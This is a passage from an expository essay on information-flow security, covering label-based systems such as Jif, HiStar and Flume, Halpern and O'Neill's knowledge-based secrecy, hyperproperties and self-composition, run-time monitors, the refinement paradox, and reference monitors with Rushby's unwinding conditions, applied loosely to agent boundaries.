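Myers and Liskov built the model into Jif, an extension of Java. The programmer labels variables, and the compiler checks the flows between them before the program runs. Checking in advance avoids a leak that run-time checks can cause. Suppose a program writes to a public file only if a secret is true, and a monitor halts the program when it attempts the forbidden write. Anyone who can see whether the program was halted learns whether the secret is true.

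Labelling took little effort in one small case, a password checker in Jif that needed only three annotations beyond ordinary Java. But Jif excluded programs that do several things at once, partly to avoid timing leaks, and in 2000 nobody had yet proved that the full language enforced noninterference. Existing software also had to be rewritten to benefit. A later system comb ines language-level and operating-system controls. According to *Laminar*, the paper describing it, language-level checks don't protect files and network connections, while operating systems are inefficient at tracking data inside a program.

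The operating systems Asbestos, HiStar and Flume put labels on whole processes (running programs) and marked private data with tags. Asbestos raised a process's label automatically when a message arrived, and this change itself leaked information. HiStar and Flume instead required the process to request the change.

HiStar also has no equivalent of the all-powerful root account that undermined Clark and Wilson's separation of duty on Unix. Any process can create a new tag, and owning one tag gives no power over any other. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates this design with a virus scanner of over 40,000 lines of code, which has to read a user's private files and could therefore steal them. On HiStar, reading the files gives the scanner a tag that cuts it off from the network, and only a 110-line program can remove the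 tag and report the result to the user. Someone worried about theft has to trust those 110 lines and the core of the operating system, but not the scanner.

Flume (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, 2007) brought similar protection to Linux. It separates the power to add a tag from the power to remove it. Any process may add Bob's tag and then read his files, but only processes that Bob trusts can remove the tag and send the data out.

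In one example, Bob wants to arrange a meeting with Alice without showing her his whole calendar. He starts a process that carries both of their tags but can remove only his. It reads both calendars, finds times when both are free, removes Bob's tag and writes the times to a file. The file still has Alice's tag, so she can release it and Bob can't, even though his process wrote it. Alice picks a time and replies in the same way.

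Krohn and colleagues also adapted an existing 91,000-line wiki program. They moved its access rules into a security module of about 1,000 lines and changed roughly 1,000 lines elsewhere. The changes closed at least three security holes but made the wiki 34% slower at writing pages and 43% slower at reading them.

Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, proved a version of noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume. It covers tags like Bob's, which any process may add but only privileged processes may remove. Processes that carry such a tag and can't remove it can't affect what unprivileged processes without the tag observe, except through a process that can remove it. This holds whatever programs the users run, with probability at least 1 − 2^−ε, where the administrator chooses ε. If ε is 100, the chance of failure is less than one in 10³⁰.

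The theorem is probabilistic because the numbers that identify processes can carry a message. If the system numbered processes in order, a process with secrets could start seven new ones, and a process without the tag would see the next number jump by seven. The model instead draws numbers at random from an enormous range and keeps those for different labels apart, so a guess has only a tiny chance of succeeding. Krohn and Tromer say the same proof works for integrity. But they proved the theorem for the model, not for Flume's 30,000 lines of code, and the model leaves out timing and shared hardware such as the processor and disk.

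### Shared secrets, households and joint projects

Critch's four parts describe one agent at a time. With labels, the same thing could lie inside several agents' boundaries at once, with each agent keeping a separate claim on it. This is an inference, since the label model is about data in computers.

The simplest case is a shared secret. Ann and her brother Ben both know that a genetic illness runs in their family. If the label is {Ann: Ann, Ben; Ben: Ann, Ben}, both may read the information and neither can release it alone.

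A household is harder because it can be represented as one owner or as several. Myers and Liskov represent a group as a principal for which every member can act. If "Household" owns the policy on Ann and Ben's electricity readings, either of them can waive it without asking the other. If the readings show when each person is at home, both should probably have to agree, so the label needs Ann and Ben as separate owners.

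Partners in a joint project may want something between these two rules. Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, want to let any two of them publish their shared data. They can set up three groups, AB, AC and BC, and give each group its own policy on the data. Laboratory A can remove the policies of AB and AC by itself, but it needs B or C to remove the policy of BC. The same goes for B and C, so publishing requires any two of the laboratories.

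None of these arrangements requires Ann and Ben to agree on whose secrets matter more, and neither person can waive the other's claim. This is a problem in an emergency, because a hospital that Ann has never dealt with can't get her records unless she arranged beforehand for someone to act for her.

The model also assumes that the system can identify the principals. A guest's movements show up in the electricity readings too, but the guest owns no policy on them. Someone must also label the data honestly at the source, because if the clinic enters Ann's results without her policy, the system will enforce only the clinic's. Outputs need honest labels as well, and Myers and Liskov point out that a printer's label should cover everyone who can read what it prints.

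All the parties have to trust the platform that enforces the labels. If WebTax ran on a computer that Bob controlled, he could copy the firm's database. *A Cryptographic Decentralized Label Model* (Vaughan and Zdancewic, 2007) reduces this dependence by encrypting data so that it can be read only with the keys its label requires. But a program usually has to decrypt data to use it, and whoever controls the machine could read it then. A bigger gap is that Myers and Liskov treat users as outside the system, so once Ben has read the family secret, no label restricts whom he tells.

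### When restrictions pile up

Combining data never removes a policy, so information from many owners can become almost impossible to release. Suppose a clinic wants to publish a statistic based on 20 patients' records, and each patient independently has a 95% chance of agreeing. The chance that all agree is about 36%, or about 8% with 50 patients. If each patient permits only herself and the clinic, the clinic can still read the statistic. But if one patient permits only herself, nobody can read it, including her.

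Myers and Liskov use the term "label creep" for labels' tendency to become too restrictive. The University of Washington's *HiStar*, a set of course questions, describes the related problem of over-tainting, using the example of a web server that picks up Alice's tag by reading her files. A server that had read every user's files would need every user's consent before it could send a page to any of them. HiStar's web server avoids this by running separate processes for each connection, so one user's tag doesn't reach another user's page. People can't separate their work this way because, like the general with the top secret clearance, they remember what they have read, so a law firm may give a second client to a different lawyer.

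Another remedy is to reduce the number of owners. In a medical study that Myers and Liskov describe, the patients let a trusted program act for them. It removes identifying details, then replaces each patient's policy with one that the researchers own. The researchers can then publish their results without asking every patient again. But the patients no longer have a veto, so their privacy depends on whether the program removed enough detail and whether the study is large enough to hide each patient.

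## Secrecy as a limit on what another agent can know

If Ann leaves work early every Tuesday and the hospital runs only one clinic that day, her employer can work out that she is ill without reading her medical records. Labels on her files don't prevent this, and noninterference covers it only if someone has listed her absences among the outputs. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, instead define secrecy by what the observer can know. One agent keeps total secrecy from another if the second can never rule out any state the first might be in.

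### What an observer knows

Each agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it, such as the messages it has received and the reading on its clock. A global state consists of every agent's local state and the state of the environment. A run is a complete history of the global state over time, and a system is the set of all possible runs. A point (r, m) is a run r together with a time m.

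An agent can't distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both. The set Kᵢ(r, m) consists of all points where agent i has the same local state as at (r, m). Agent i knows a fact at (r, m) if the fact is true at every point in that set.

Suppose an embassy is either calm or in crisis, and a passer-by at midnight sees whether its windows are lit. The staff sometimes work late when things are calm and always do in a crisis, so three combinations are possible: calm and dark, calm and lit, and crisis and lit. If the windows are dark, the embassy is calm in every run that fits what the passer-by sees, so he knows it is calm. If they are lit, he can't tell whether it is calm or in crisis.

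Formally, agent j maintains total secrecy with respect to agent i if, for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′),

Kᵢ(r, m) ∩ Kⱼ(r′, m′) ≠ ∅.

In other words, every possible local state of i must be able to occur together with every possible local state of j. The embassy fails this condition because no run combines a crisis with dark windows. It would meet the condition if the staff sometimes drew the blinds in a crisis.

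Halpern and O'Neill prove that total secrecy holds exactly when agent i never knows any fact that depends only on agent j's local state, apart from facts that are true throughout the system. A designer who finds this too strict could list the facts that must stay secret and declassify one by taking it off the list.

Almost every system fails total secrecy, so Halpern and O'Neill weaken it in two ways. Total f-secrecy protects only the part of j's state that a function f picks out. Synchronous secrecy allows for clocks. An observer who knows that it is noon can rule out any state the other agent could have only at midnight, so this definition compares only points at the same time. It requires that Kᵢ(r, m) ∩ Kⱼ(r′, m) ≠ ∅ for all runs r and r′ and every time m.

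Synchronous secrecy can miss a leak if agents forget things. Suppose a clerk learns on Monday what orders the ambassador will receive on Tuesday, but forgets them by Tuesday. The definition can still hold, because he never knows anything about her current state, even though he knew about her future one. If both agents remember everything, synchronous secrecy also covers past and future states. Halpern and O'Neill therefore recommend proving secrecy on the assumption that agents have perfect memory.

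### Older definitions as special cases

The underlying idea is David Sutherland's nondeducibility, from 1986. Sutherland starts with a set of possible worlds and two functions, g and h, that give what each of two parties sees in a world. No information flows between the parties if, for every value of g and every value of h, some world has both. Total secrecy and f-secrecy are instances of nondeducibility in which the worlds are points.

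Three other definitions become kinds of synchronous secrecy when users type inputs and receive outputs in step with a shared clock:

- **Separability**, which requires that any history Low could see be able to occur with any history High could see, is synchronous secrecy for everything High sees and does.
- **Generalized noninterference** is synchronous secrecy for High's inputs.
- **Nondeducibility on strategies** is synchronous secrecy for High's method of choosing inputs.

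The first two matches are exact only if the system includes every infinite history whose finite beginnings are all possible. Otherwise, a system can fail separability because of something Low could learn only by watching forever. Halpern and O'Neill think it unreasonable to count this as a leak, since agents make observations at finite times.

All of these definitions consider only which states are possible, not how probable they are, so the machine described earlier that prints either the real PIN or a random one satisfies them. It fails the probabilistic version of synchronous secrecy, which requires that the probability i assigns to each of j's local states at a given time not depend on what i has observed. If both agents share a prior, their local states at that time are then statistically independent, with zero mutual information.

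### A random bit and a perfect message

In 1990 Wittbold and Johnson showed that a system can hide everything High types and still let High send Low any message. In Halpern and O'Neill's simplified version, the system shows High a random bit b at each step. At the next step High types a bit, and the system shows Low the exclusive-or of that bit and b, which is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ.

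Low can't deduce what High typed. If Low sees 1, High may have typed 1 when b was 0, or 0 when b was 1. The system therefore satisfies generalized noninterference. But High sees b before typing, and can send a message by typing the exclusive-or of the message and b:

| b | Message | High types | Low sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Low sees the message every time, because b cancels out. Adding probabilities to the definition doesn't help if it still protects only the input. Suppose b is a fair coin toss. When Low sees a message of 1, High is equally likely to have typed 0 or 1, so what Low sees carries no information about the input. If the message is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, Low receives one bit of information about the message per step.

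A staircase light with a switch at each end can work in the same way. Suppose the light is on when the two switches are in opposite positions. The embassy's cleaner leaves the upstairs switch in a random position each evening, and a spy on the staff then looks at it and sets the downstairs one. Someone watching from the street can't tell which way the spy's switch points, but the spy can turn the light on or off to send whatever he likes. (Critch's exfiltration would be zero here, because the message leaves through the spy's hand, which is part of his active boundary.)

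Secrecy therefore has to cover High's strategies, which specify what High will type next given everything High has seen and done so far. Nondeducibility on strategies requires that anything Low could see in some run also be possible under every strategy High could use. The exclusive-or system fails this requirement because a Low user who sees a 1 can rule out the strategy "always send 0".

Halpern and O'Neill attribute the leak to a model of High that records inputs and outputs but omits the strategy behind them, rather than to generalized noninterference itself. Once High's local state includes the strategy, ordinary synchronous secrecy can protect it. People often need to hide their strategies more than their actions. A poker player, for example, bets in full view of the table but has to hide how his bets depend on his cards.

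Since a Trojan horse's choice of strategy has no sensible probability, Halpern and O'Neill define the probabilistic version in terms of evidence. They compare the problem to testing a coin that may be fair or double-headed. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as likely from a double-headed coin as from a fair one, so they are strong evidence that the coin is double-headed, even for someone with no idea how common such coins are. Low gets no evidence about High's strategy if everything Low might observe has the same probability under every strategy High might use. Halpern and O'Neill prove that this condition is equivalent to the probabilistic noninterference of Gray and Syverson.

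The staircase light fails this test because it is never on if the spy keeps it off, but is on half the time if he sets his switch without looking at the other one.

### Which way the information went

Total secrecy is symmetric, since swapping i and j leaves the definition unchanged. If the passer-by can sometimes rule out a crisis by looking at the windows, then the staff can sometimes rule out something about what he sees. In a crisis, for example, they know he sees lit windows. The probabilistic synchronous version is also symmetric if the agents have the same prior probabilities, because statistical independence is symmetric.

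McLean argued that nondeducibility describes shared information rather than information flow. He thought it better suited to compartments, where neither side should learn about the other, than to security levels, where information may move up. In his example, Low picks a number and the system shows it to High, who must then pick a different one. If Low picks 7, Low can deduce that High didn't pick 7, which violates nondeducibility. McLean considered the system secure because information actually flows from Low to High.

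One could object that Low does learn something about High's choice, and would know it exactly if there were only two numbers. But Low would know it then because Low had dictated it.

Total secrecy fails under both exfiltration and infiltration, which is a serious problem for an account that must tell them apart. The jailer knows about the prisoner because he controls him, while a spy knows about the embassy because information got out. Total secrecy also fails when neither has happened. If Ben tells Ann a joke and can see that she heard it, he knows something about her local state, although he has neither bypassed her senses nor read her mind.

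Halpern and O'Neill reply that f-secrecy is not symmetric in general. A designer can protect High's inputs and leave High's outputs unprotected, which lets Low send High information. Ben can then tell Ann a joke, as long as the protected part of her state doesn't include having heard it. This doesn't help with McLean's numbers, because High's choice is an input. The protected part can't depend on Low in any way that would let Low rule out one of its values, which is much the same limit that fixed labels had.

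Time gives a better way to recover the direction. Suppose Low chooses 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and one step later High must choose the other number. The two choices then share one bit of mutual information, which is symmetric. But over that step, Low's present state gives one bit about High's next state, while High's present state gives nothing about Low's next state. McLean's Flow Model and Critch's two measures both use this asymmetry. An account of boundaries that started from secrecy would have to add something similar or test the direction by intervening.

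### Applying secrecy to agents

Halpern and O'Neill's definitions apply to anything that has local states, because they don't mention files, wires or channels. That makes them easier to carry over to organisms and institutions than most models from computer security. But they also require a set of possible runs, which a program or protocol generates in the case of a computer. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for an embassy, so the modeller has to decide which histories count as possible, and that decision can determine the result. If the modeller includes one run in which the staff sit through a crisis with the lights off, the embassy has total secrecy, even if the staff would never do this. Assigning probabilities to the runs would show how unlikely that one is, but the modeller would have to supply the probabilities too.

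The definition of knowledge also treats every observer as knowing the modeller's set of runs. For example, a tourist who sees that an embassy's windows are dark "knows", on this definition, that the embassy is calm, even if he has no idea that diplomats work late in a crisis.

Total secrecy doesn't protect some facts about an agent because they don't depend on its local state alone. Suppose a clinic may send Ben one message, which Ann doesn't see, but only if she hasn't yet opened her test results. Ben has no clock, so when the message arrives, he can't tell whether she has opened them since. He knows nothing about her current state, and total secrecy holds. But he knows that she hadn't opened them when the clinic sent the message. Halpern and O'Neill call this lack of protection a potential weakness, though they could not construct a case in which it did any harm.

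A more obvious difficulty is that agents in this framework know every logical consequence of their information. Someone who sees the number 8,633 knows that its prime factors are 89 and 97, because those are its factors in every possible run. The same holds for a number with hundreds of digits that nobody could factor in practice, so the definition treats much of modern encryption as hiding nothing. The definition also shares a fault with Critch's exfiltration, because it implies that the rival who reads the analyst's forecast over her shoulder learns nothing new.

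Gray and Syverson assume attackers have unlimited computing power so that their guarantee doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. That assumption is sensible for an engineer who doesn't know who will attack, but it poorly describes what a neighbour or a business rival finds out. Halpern and O'Neill suggest replacing knowledge with algorithmic knowledge, which covers only what an agent can compute. The rival would then gain something by reading the forecast, because he couldn't have produced it in the time available. They only outline this idea, along with another that would allow a limited number of bits of mutual information between the agents' states.

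In *Agent-based Epistemic Secrecy*, Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner define secrecy in terms of belief instead of knowledge, and take the viewpoint of the agent who has something to hide. Each secret specifies a fact, the agent who shouldn't believe it, and a standard for what counts as believing it. The standard can be a probability threshold, and a lower threshold gives stronger protection. Ann might not want her employer even to suspect that she is ill, but mind her neighbour believing it only if the neighbour is nearly certain. She could set the thresholds at 20% for the employer and 95% for the neighbour. If she expects that mentioning a hospital appointment would make either of them think she is 50% likely to be ill, she can mention it to the neighbour but not to the employer.

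An agent preserves secrecy under this definition if none of its actions lead to a state in which it thinks someone believes one of its secrets. This definition is much closer to how people manage what others know about them, and it doesn't require a complete list of possible histories of the world. But it depends on the agent's estimate of what others believe. Ann could satisfy the definition even if her employer read her medical file, as long as she never suspected it.

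## Why one history cannot show that a boundary held

Noninterference and the secrecy conditions all compare what happened with what could have happened instead, so a record of what happened isn't enough to test them. For example, whether the embassy's lit windows gave anything away last night depends on whether they would also have been lit if there had been no crisis. A guard's log can't settle that, even if it records that no alarm sounded.

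### Properties of one run and of many

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) base their classification of security policies on this difference. A trace is one complete record of a system's states, and they treat a system as the set of all traces it could produce. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces. A system satisfies it if all of the system's traces are in the set, so an inspector can judge each trace separately. "No alarm sounds" is a trace property, and so is a rule that a program may not use the network after reading a file.

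A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of traces. Suppose a company promises that its website's average response time, over all possible runs, is at most one second. A slow run doesn't break the promise if enough other runs are fast, so judging that run requires knowing about the others.

Noninterference is also a hyperproperty. In the shared-counter example, the trace in which Low sees "odd" shows a violation only when compared with the trace in which High does nothing. Those two traces are enough to show the violation only because the machine is deterministic.

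### How many runs it takes to refute a policy

A safety property can fail only through a bad event that is detectable in finite time and irreversible. Clarkson and Schneider extend this to hypersafety, where the bad event is a finite set of unfinished traces. If the set never needs more than k traces, the policy is called k-safety. Noninterference for deterministic machines is 2-safety, since two traces are enough to show a violation.

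Some policies need more than two runs to show a violation. For example, a system might split a secret into five shares, all needed to reconstruct it, and output one share per run. An observer may then need five runs to show that the system reveals the whole secret. A policy that covers secrets with any number of shares is still hypersafety, but no fixed number of runs is enough to show every violation.

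With a hyperliveness policy, by contrast, any finite set of unfinished traces could still come from a system that satisfies the policy. Generalized noninterference, for example, requires certain alternative runs to be possible, and the system might still produce one that nobody has seen yet. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety policy and a hyperliveness policy.

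| Policy | Class | Observations that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Safety | One run |
| Noninterference for deterministic machines | 2-safety | Two runs |
| Observational determinism (runs that start the same for Low go on looking the same to Low) | 2-safety | Two runs |
| Generalized noninterference and nondeducibility | Hyperliveness | No finite set of runs |
| Probabilistic noninterference with finitely many states | Hypersafety | A finite set of runs that record their own probabilities |

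The last entry is more optimistic than it looks because Clarkson and Schneider include the probability of each step in the trace. A real observer sees only what happened and has to estimate the probabilities from many runs.

### Running two copies

Engineers can check a 2-safety policy by self-composition, which treats two copies of a program as one larger program. They rename the second copy's variables, so that a public variable l becomes l′, and then check that if l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ at the end, whatever secrets the two copies are given. This is an ordinary property of each trace of the larger program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety policy for a system is equivalent to some safety property of k copies running side by side.

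For example, suppose a program sets l to 1 if a secret salary is above 50 thousand and to 0 otherwise. If the salaries in the two copies are 40 and 60 thousand, l and l′ differ, so the program fails. Trying every pair of secrets is usually impractical, since a 32-bit secret has about nine billion billion pairs of values. A prover instead looks for a condition that every step preserves. For the repaired counter machine, the condition is that both copies have the same low counter. This condition also made two states look the same to Low in the unwinding proof.

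*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, a 2014 paper, introduced a language for stating such policies, HyperLTL. Ordinary temporal logics describe one trace at a time, with operators such as G for "at every moment". HyperLTL adds "for every trace" (∀) and "for some trace" (∃). Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes observational determinism as

∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′),

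which requires that any two traces π and π′ with the same public input l always have the same public output o.

Generalized noninterference also needs an ∃. For every two traces, there must be a third that combines the High inputs of one with the Low inputs and outputs of the other. This makes checking harder, because the checker can't just look for a bad pair of traces. According to Finkbeiner, the memory needed to check observational determinism grows with the logarithm of the system's size, while for generalized noninterference it can grow polynomially. Each further switch between ∀ and ∃ can add another exponential to this growth.

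The tool MCHyper uses self-composition for formulas without such switches. AutoHyper handles any HyperLTL formula, but only for systems with finitely many states, and it often runs out of time or memory. *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) presents a faster successor. Of 120 test problems, it settled 22 that neither of the two earlier tools of the same kind could within the time limit.

One of Pacheco's examples is a program with three threads that compares a countdown with a secret three-bit PIN. The tool OmegaHyper found a run with the PIN 001 whose public result no other PIN could produce. When the PIN had to start above the countdown, the tool proved that this leak couldn't happen. Even with eight possible PINs, the leaky program has 9,342 states, which OmegaHyper's compression reduces to 731. Other tools examine only runs up to a certain length, so they can find leaks in larger systems but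 can't in general prove that a system has none.

### What a monitor can enforce

These tools analyse a program before it runs. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* considers what a monitor can enforce by watching a single run and halting the program before it breaks a rule. The monitor can't observe what the program would have done with other inputs, so it has to assess each run by itself. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor can't let it continue even if later steps could correct the violation, because the program might stop before then. It also has to reject any bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that only safety properties meet these conditions.

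So a monitor of this kind can't enforce exactly the absence of information flow, but it can enforce a stricter rule that implies that absence. The small firm's monitor could stop any program that has read the payroll file from writing to the lobby terminal, but this would also block a harmless message that the lift is out of order.

Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. A monitor can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer, because halting a program doesn't stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

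Later monitors can do more by running the program more than once. In secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens introduced in 2010, the system runs several copies of the program with different secret inputs. The firm could replace every salary with zero in one copy's input and send only that copy's output to the lobby. If the copies can't communicate, that output can't reveal the salaries, however badly the program is written. The message about the lift still gets through. But running several copies takes more computation, and a program that is supposed to publish the average salary would publish zero.

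A monitor can also store earlier sessions and compare each new one with them. After 1,000 sessions there are 499,500 pairs, and the monitor can find bad pairs only among sessions that took place. Halting the program when it finds one may also leak information, as can the run-time checks that Jif avoids.

### The refinement paradox

Engineers often begin with a loose specification and make it more definite in stages. Each stage is a refinement, which allows only behaviours that the previous stage allowed. Refinement preserves trace properties, because every remaining trace was already acceptable, but it can break many security policies.

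Let h be a secret bit and l a public output. A specification allows every combination of their values, so there are four possible runs. An observer who sees only l can't tell whether h is 0 or 1, so the specification satisfies nondeducibility. Suppose a programmer writes a program that keeps only the two runs in which l = h. The program satisfies the specification in the usual sense, because the specification allows both runs, but the observer can now learn h from l. If h is a fair coin toss, the program leaks one bit.

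The remaining two runs had satisfied the policy only because the two deleted runs existed. Deleting runs can remove ones that a policy requires, but it can't create a bad pair. This is why, as Clarkson and Schneider prove, refinement preserves every hypersafety policy but not generalized noninterference.

The paradox arises because "the output may be 0 or 1" can mean either that the machine will choose unpredictably or that the programmer is free to choose. The argument for security relies on the first meaning, while the refinement relies on the second. A specification that required l to be a fair coin toss, independent of h, would rule out l = h. But as Clarkson and Schneider point out, designers often leave a choice open because they don't know the probabilities.

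### Replies to the paradox

In 1995, A. W. Roscoe answered this problem by requiring that the system look deterministic to Low. The specification with four runs then fails, because l can differ between runs that looked the same to Low at the start. A program that always outputs 0 passes, and so does any refinement of a program that passes. But the requirement also rules out harmless variation, such as showing the visitor a fair coin toss.

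Determinism has another advantage. In *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang (2012) show that in a nondeterministic system, High may be able to affect what Low sees even though Low can't know what High did. In one of their examples, the machine first makes a hidden choice between two branches. On one branch, High's action determines whether Low sees 0 or 1. On the other, Low may see either, whatever High does. Low doesn't know which branch the machine took, so it can't deduce what High did. A secrecy test would therefore miss High's control over what Low sees on the first branch, which is a failure of integrity for an agent in Low's position. Engelhardt and colleagues can detect this failure by requiring security from every state the machine can reach, not only from the starting state.

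Carroll Morgan restricted refinement instead of the system. A refinement must leave an observer at least as ignorant of the secret h as before. The programmer may replace "l is 0 or 1" with "l is always 0", because h could still be either, but not with "l = h", because l would then reveal h. This keeps loose specifications usable, but the programmer must check what an observer could infer at every refinement step.

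Van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, refines a system's architecture, a diagram of its domains and the flows permitted between them. Suppose a hospital's architecture lets patient records reach the public only through a press office. A designer splits "records" into wards and an archive, and "public" into newspapers and patients' families. Each original domain must contain at least one smaller domain. The new diagram may let information flow between two smaller domains only if the original let it flow between the larger domains they belong to. So it can't let a ward send records directly to a newspaper.

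Van der Meyden proves that any system complying with the refined diagram also complies with the original, under each of the five definitions of security he studies. His machines are deterministic, so the l = h program doesn't arise as a refinement of a nondeterministic machine.

He also found that giving domains less information can make a system insecure. Two of his definitions require that the public learn no more than the press office could have passed on from its own observations. If the press office used to read documents before releasing them and now forwards them in sealed envelopes, the public learns no more than before, but the system can fail these definitions because the press office no longer knows what it is releasing.

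### Agents with one history

Clarkson and Schneider's observer can reset a system at any time and start another run, but nobody can do this to a person or an embassy. The consequences for such agents are inferences from the theorems, not published results.

Some breaches appear in a single history. If a burglar climbs the embassy wall, the guard's log can record it, because "nobody climbs the wall" is a trace property. But a single history can't show whether information leaked. If the log shows lit windows on the night of a crisis, the embassy might light its windows only in a crisis, or it might light them every night.

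A long history can provide its own second copy only if the agent meets the same situation twice. In a deterministic world, an investigator testing for infiltration would need two moments with the same viscera, active boundary and passive boundary (V, A and P) but different environments. Suppose it takes 40 bits to describe V, A and P, and every description is equally likely at each step. The first repeat would come after about 1.3 million steps on average. With 300 bits, it would take more than 10⁴⁵ steps. A thermostat soon returns to an earlier state, but a person who remembers anything probably never returns to exactly the same one. The investigator could compare similar moments instead, but would then have to assume that the remaining differences don't matter.

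To test whether something influenced a person, we can use other people as rough copies of that person. The hospital that handed out two consent forms at random learned that the ticked box influenced many patients, but not which ones. A software agent is easier to test if its owner can save its state, run it twice from that state with different secrets, and compare the results.

The refinement paradox affects anyone who describes an agent in less than full detail. Suppose a psychologist's model of a clinic's receptionist allows her to greet patients with "hello" or "good morning" whether or not the clinic is losing money. In the model, the greeting reveals nothing about the clinic's finances. In fact she says "hello" only when the clinic is losing money, so any patient who notices the pattern can learn the secret. The model is accurate in the sense that it allows everything she does.

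A description that covers only one moment at a time can also hide a leak. Engelhardt and colleagues give an abstract example that can be adapted to the embassy's windows. Suppose the staff light either the left or the right window each night. Over two calm nights they light different windows, and over two nights of crisis they light the same one. Either window could be lit on any single night, whether or not there is a crisis, but someone who watches on both nights can tell whether there is one.

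Coarse descriptions can also cause false alarms. If an investigator records how bright a lamp looks to a woman but not its colour, her brain's response to a red light may count as infiltration, even though the light reached her through her eyes.

The replies to the paradox are less useful here, because nobody chose the missing details. Morgan's rule would forbid a programmer to write l = h, but the receptionist had her habit before the psychologist wrote the model. Almost every living thing would fail Roscoe's requirement, since people whose visible pasts are alike still behave differently. Van der Meyden's result is more helpful, at least as a guide. An anatomist who divides the viscera into brain and gut can check whether each connection between the smaller parts fits the coarse diagram. If they all fit, and the boundary holds in the detailed description, it also holds in the coarse one.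 The result does not support inferring from the coarse description to the detailed one, although we usually have the coarse one.

A more practical approach is to follow Schneider and enforce a stricter rule that one history can test. The embassy could draw its blinds every night, whether or not there was a crisis. A guard could walk round the building to check, and close any blind he found open. Schneider's monitor would instead halt the program, which for an organism would be worse than most leaks. If the blinds let no light through, the windows can't reveal whether the staff are working late. But the staff lose their view, and the cars in the car park or the noise of the generator could still show that they are there.

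## Reference monitors and the need for a mediated world

A guard who checks an embassy's blinds is little use if he skips a floor or takes bribes. The same is true of the mechanisms that control access on a computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, describes a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. Anderson makes three demands of the mechanism:

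- it must be tamperproof;
- it must always be invoked, with no exceptions for favoured programs;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The demands are strict because Anderson worries about a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs. He shows how a Honeywell computer of the time failed all of them. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for jobs such as reading from a disk, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off. The check was therefore not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. It was not tamperproof either, since hired attackers had repeatedly broken in. Anderson adds that even if such attackers had failed,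 nobody would have known whether the system was secure.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that a system check every access. The requirement applies during normal operation, start-up, maintenance and crash recovery, and it depends on a reliable way to identify who is making each request. They are also skeptical of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If a firm dismisses its payroll clerk at noon, a program that stored her approval at nine may still open the payroll file for her.

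They picture protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard at the door. The wall matters as much as the guard. In a computer, the hardware can check every use of memory because a program can reach memory only through the hardware.

### Rushby's assumptions

To say exactly what a working monitor does, Rushby divides a machine's state into named storage locations. For each domain u, observe(u) is the set of locations whose values u may observe, and alter(u) is the set whose values it may change. Two states look the same to u if every location in observe(u) has the same value in both. Rushby assumes the following about any action by u:

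- **Outputs:** if two states look the same to u, the action has the same output in both.
- **New values:** if two states look the same to u, and the action changes a location in at least one of them, that location ends up with the same value in both.
- **Changes:** the action changes only locations in alter(u).

The assumption about new values covers only locations that the action changes. Without that restriction, a visitor's harmless action would fail the test just because the payroll file, which the action never touches, held different salaries in the two states.

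A machine can satisfy all this and still leak, if someone has drawn up the lists badly. Rushby's theorem therefore adds two conditions on the lists. Write u ⇝ v for "u may influence v":

- **Nesting:** if u ⇝ v, then observe(u) ⊆ observe(v).
- **Overlap:** if any location is in both alter(u) and observe(v), then u ⇝ v.

The three assumptions and two conditions together imply noninterference. The proof shows that "looks the same", as defined here, satisfies the unwinding conditions.

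To see why each requirement is needed, suppose the payroll clerk may observe the salaries and a notice on the lobby terminal, but may alter only the salaries. Visitors may observe and alter only the notice. This policy lets visitors influence the clerk but doesn't let the clerk influence visitors. In each row below, one requirement fails while the others hold, and a visitor learns a salary.

| What fails | How the salary gets out |
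|---|---|
| Outputs | The command that shows a visitor the notice also prints a salary |
| New values | A visitor presses "refresh", which copies a salary into the notice |
| Changes | The clerk's "save" command writes a salary into the notice, although the notice isn't on her alter list |
| Overlap | The firm adds the notice to the clerk's alter list, and she posts a salary there |
| Nesting | The firm adds an auditor, who may influence visitors, observe salaries and alter the notice, and he posts a salary |

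Nesting rules out go-betweens such as the auditor or an agent's boundary. If V ⇝ A and A ⇝ E, nesting requires letting the environment observe everything the viscera can. Rushby therefore proves a separate unwinding theorem for policies that aren't transitive, using a definition by Haigh and Young. Their purge keeps an action if permitted intermediaries act afterwards in an order that could carry its effects to the observer. If the clerk changes a salary and the auditor then acts, the purge keeps the clerk's action in the history used to judge what visitors see. If the auditor does nothing afterwards, the purge deletes it. Visitors may therefore learn about the salary only through the auditor.

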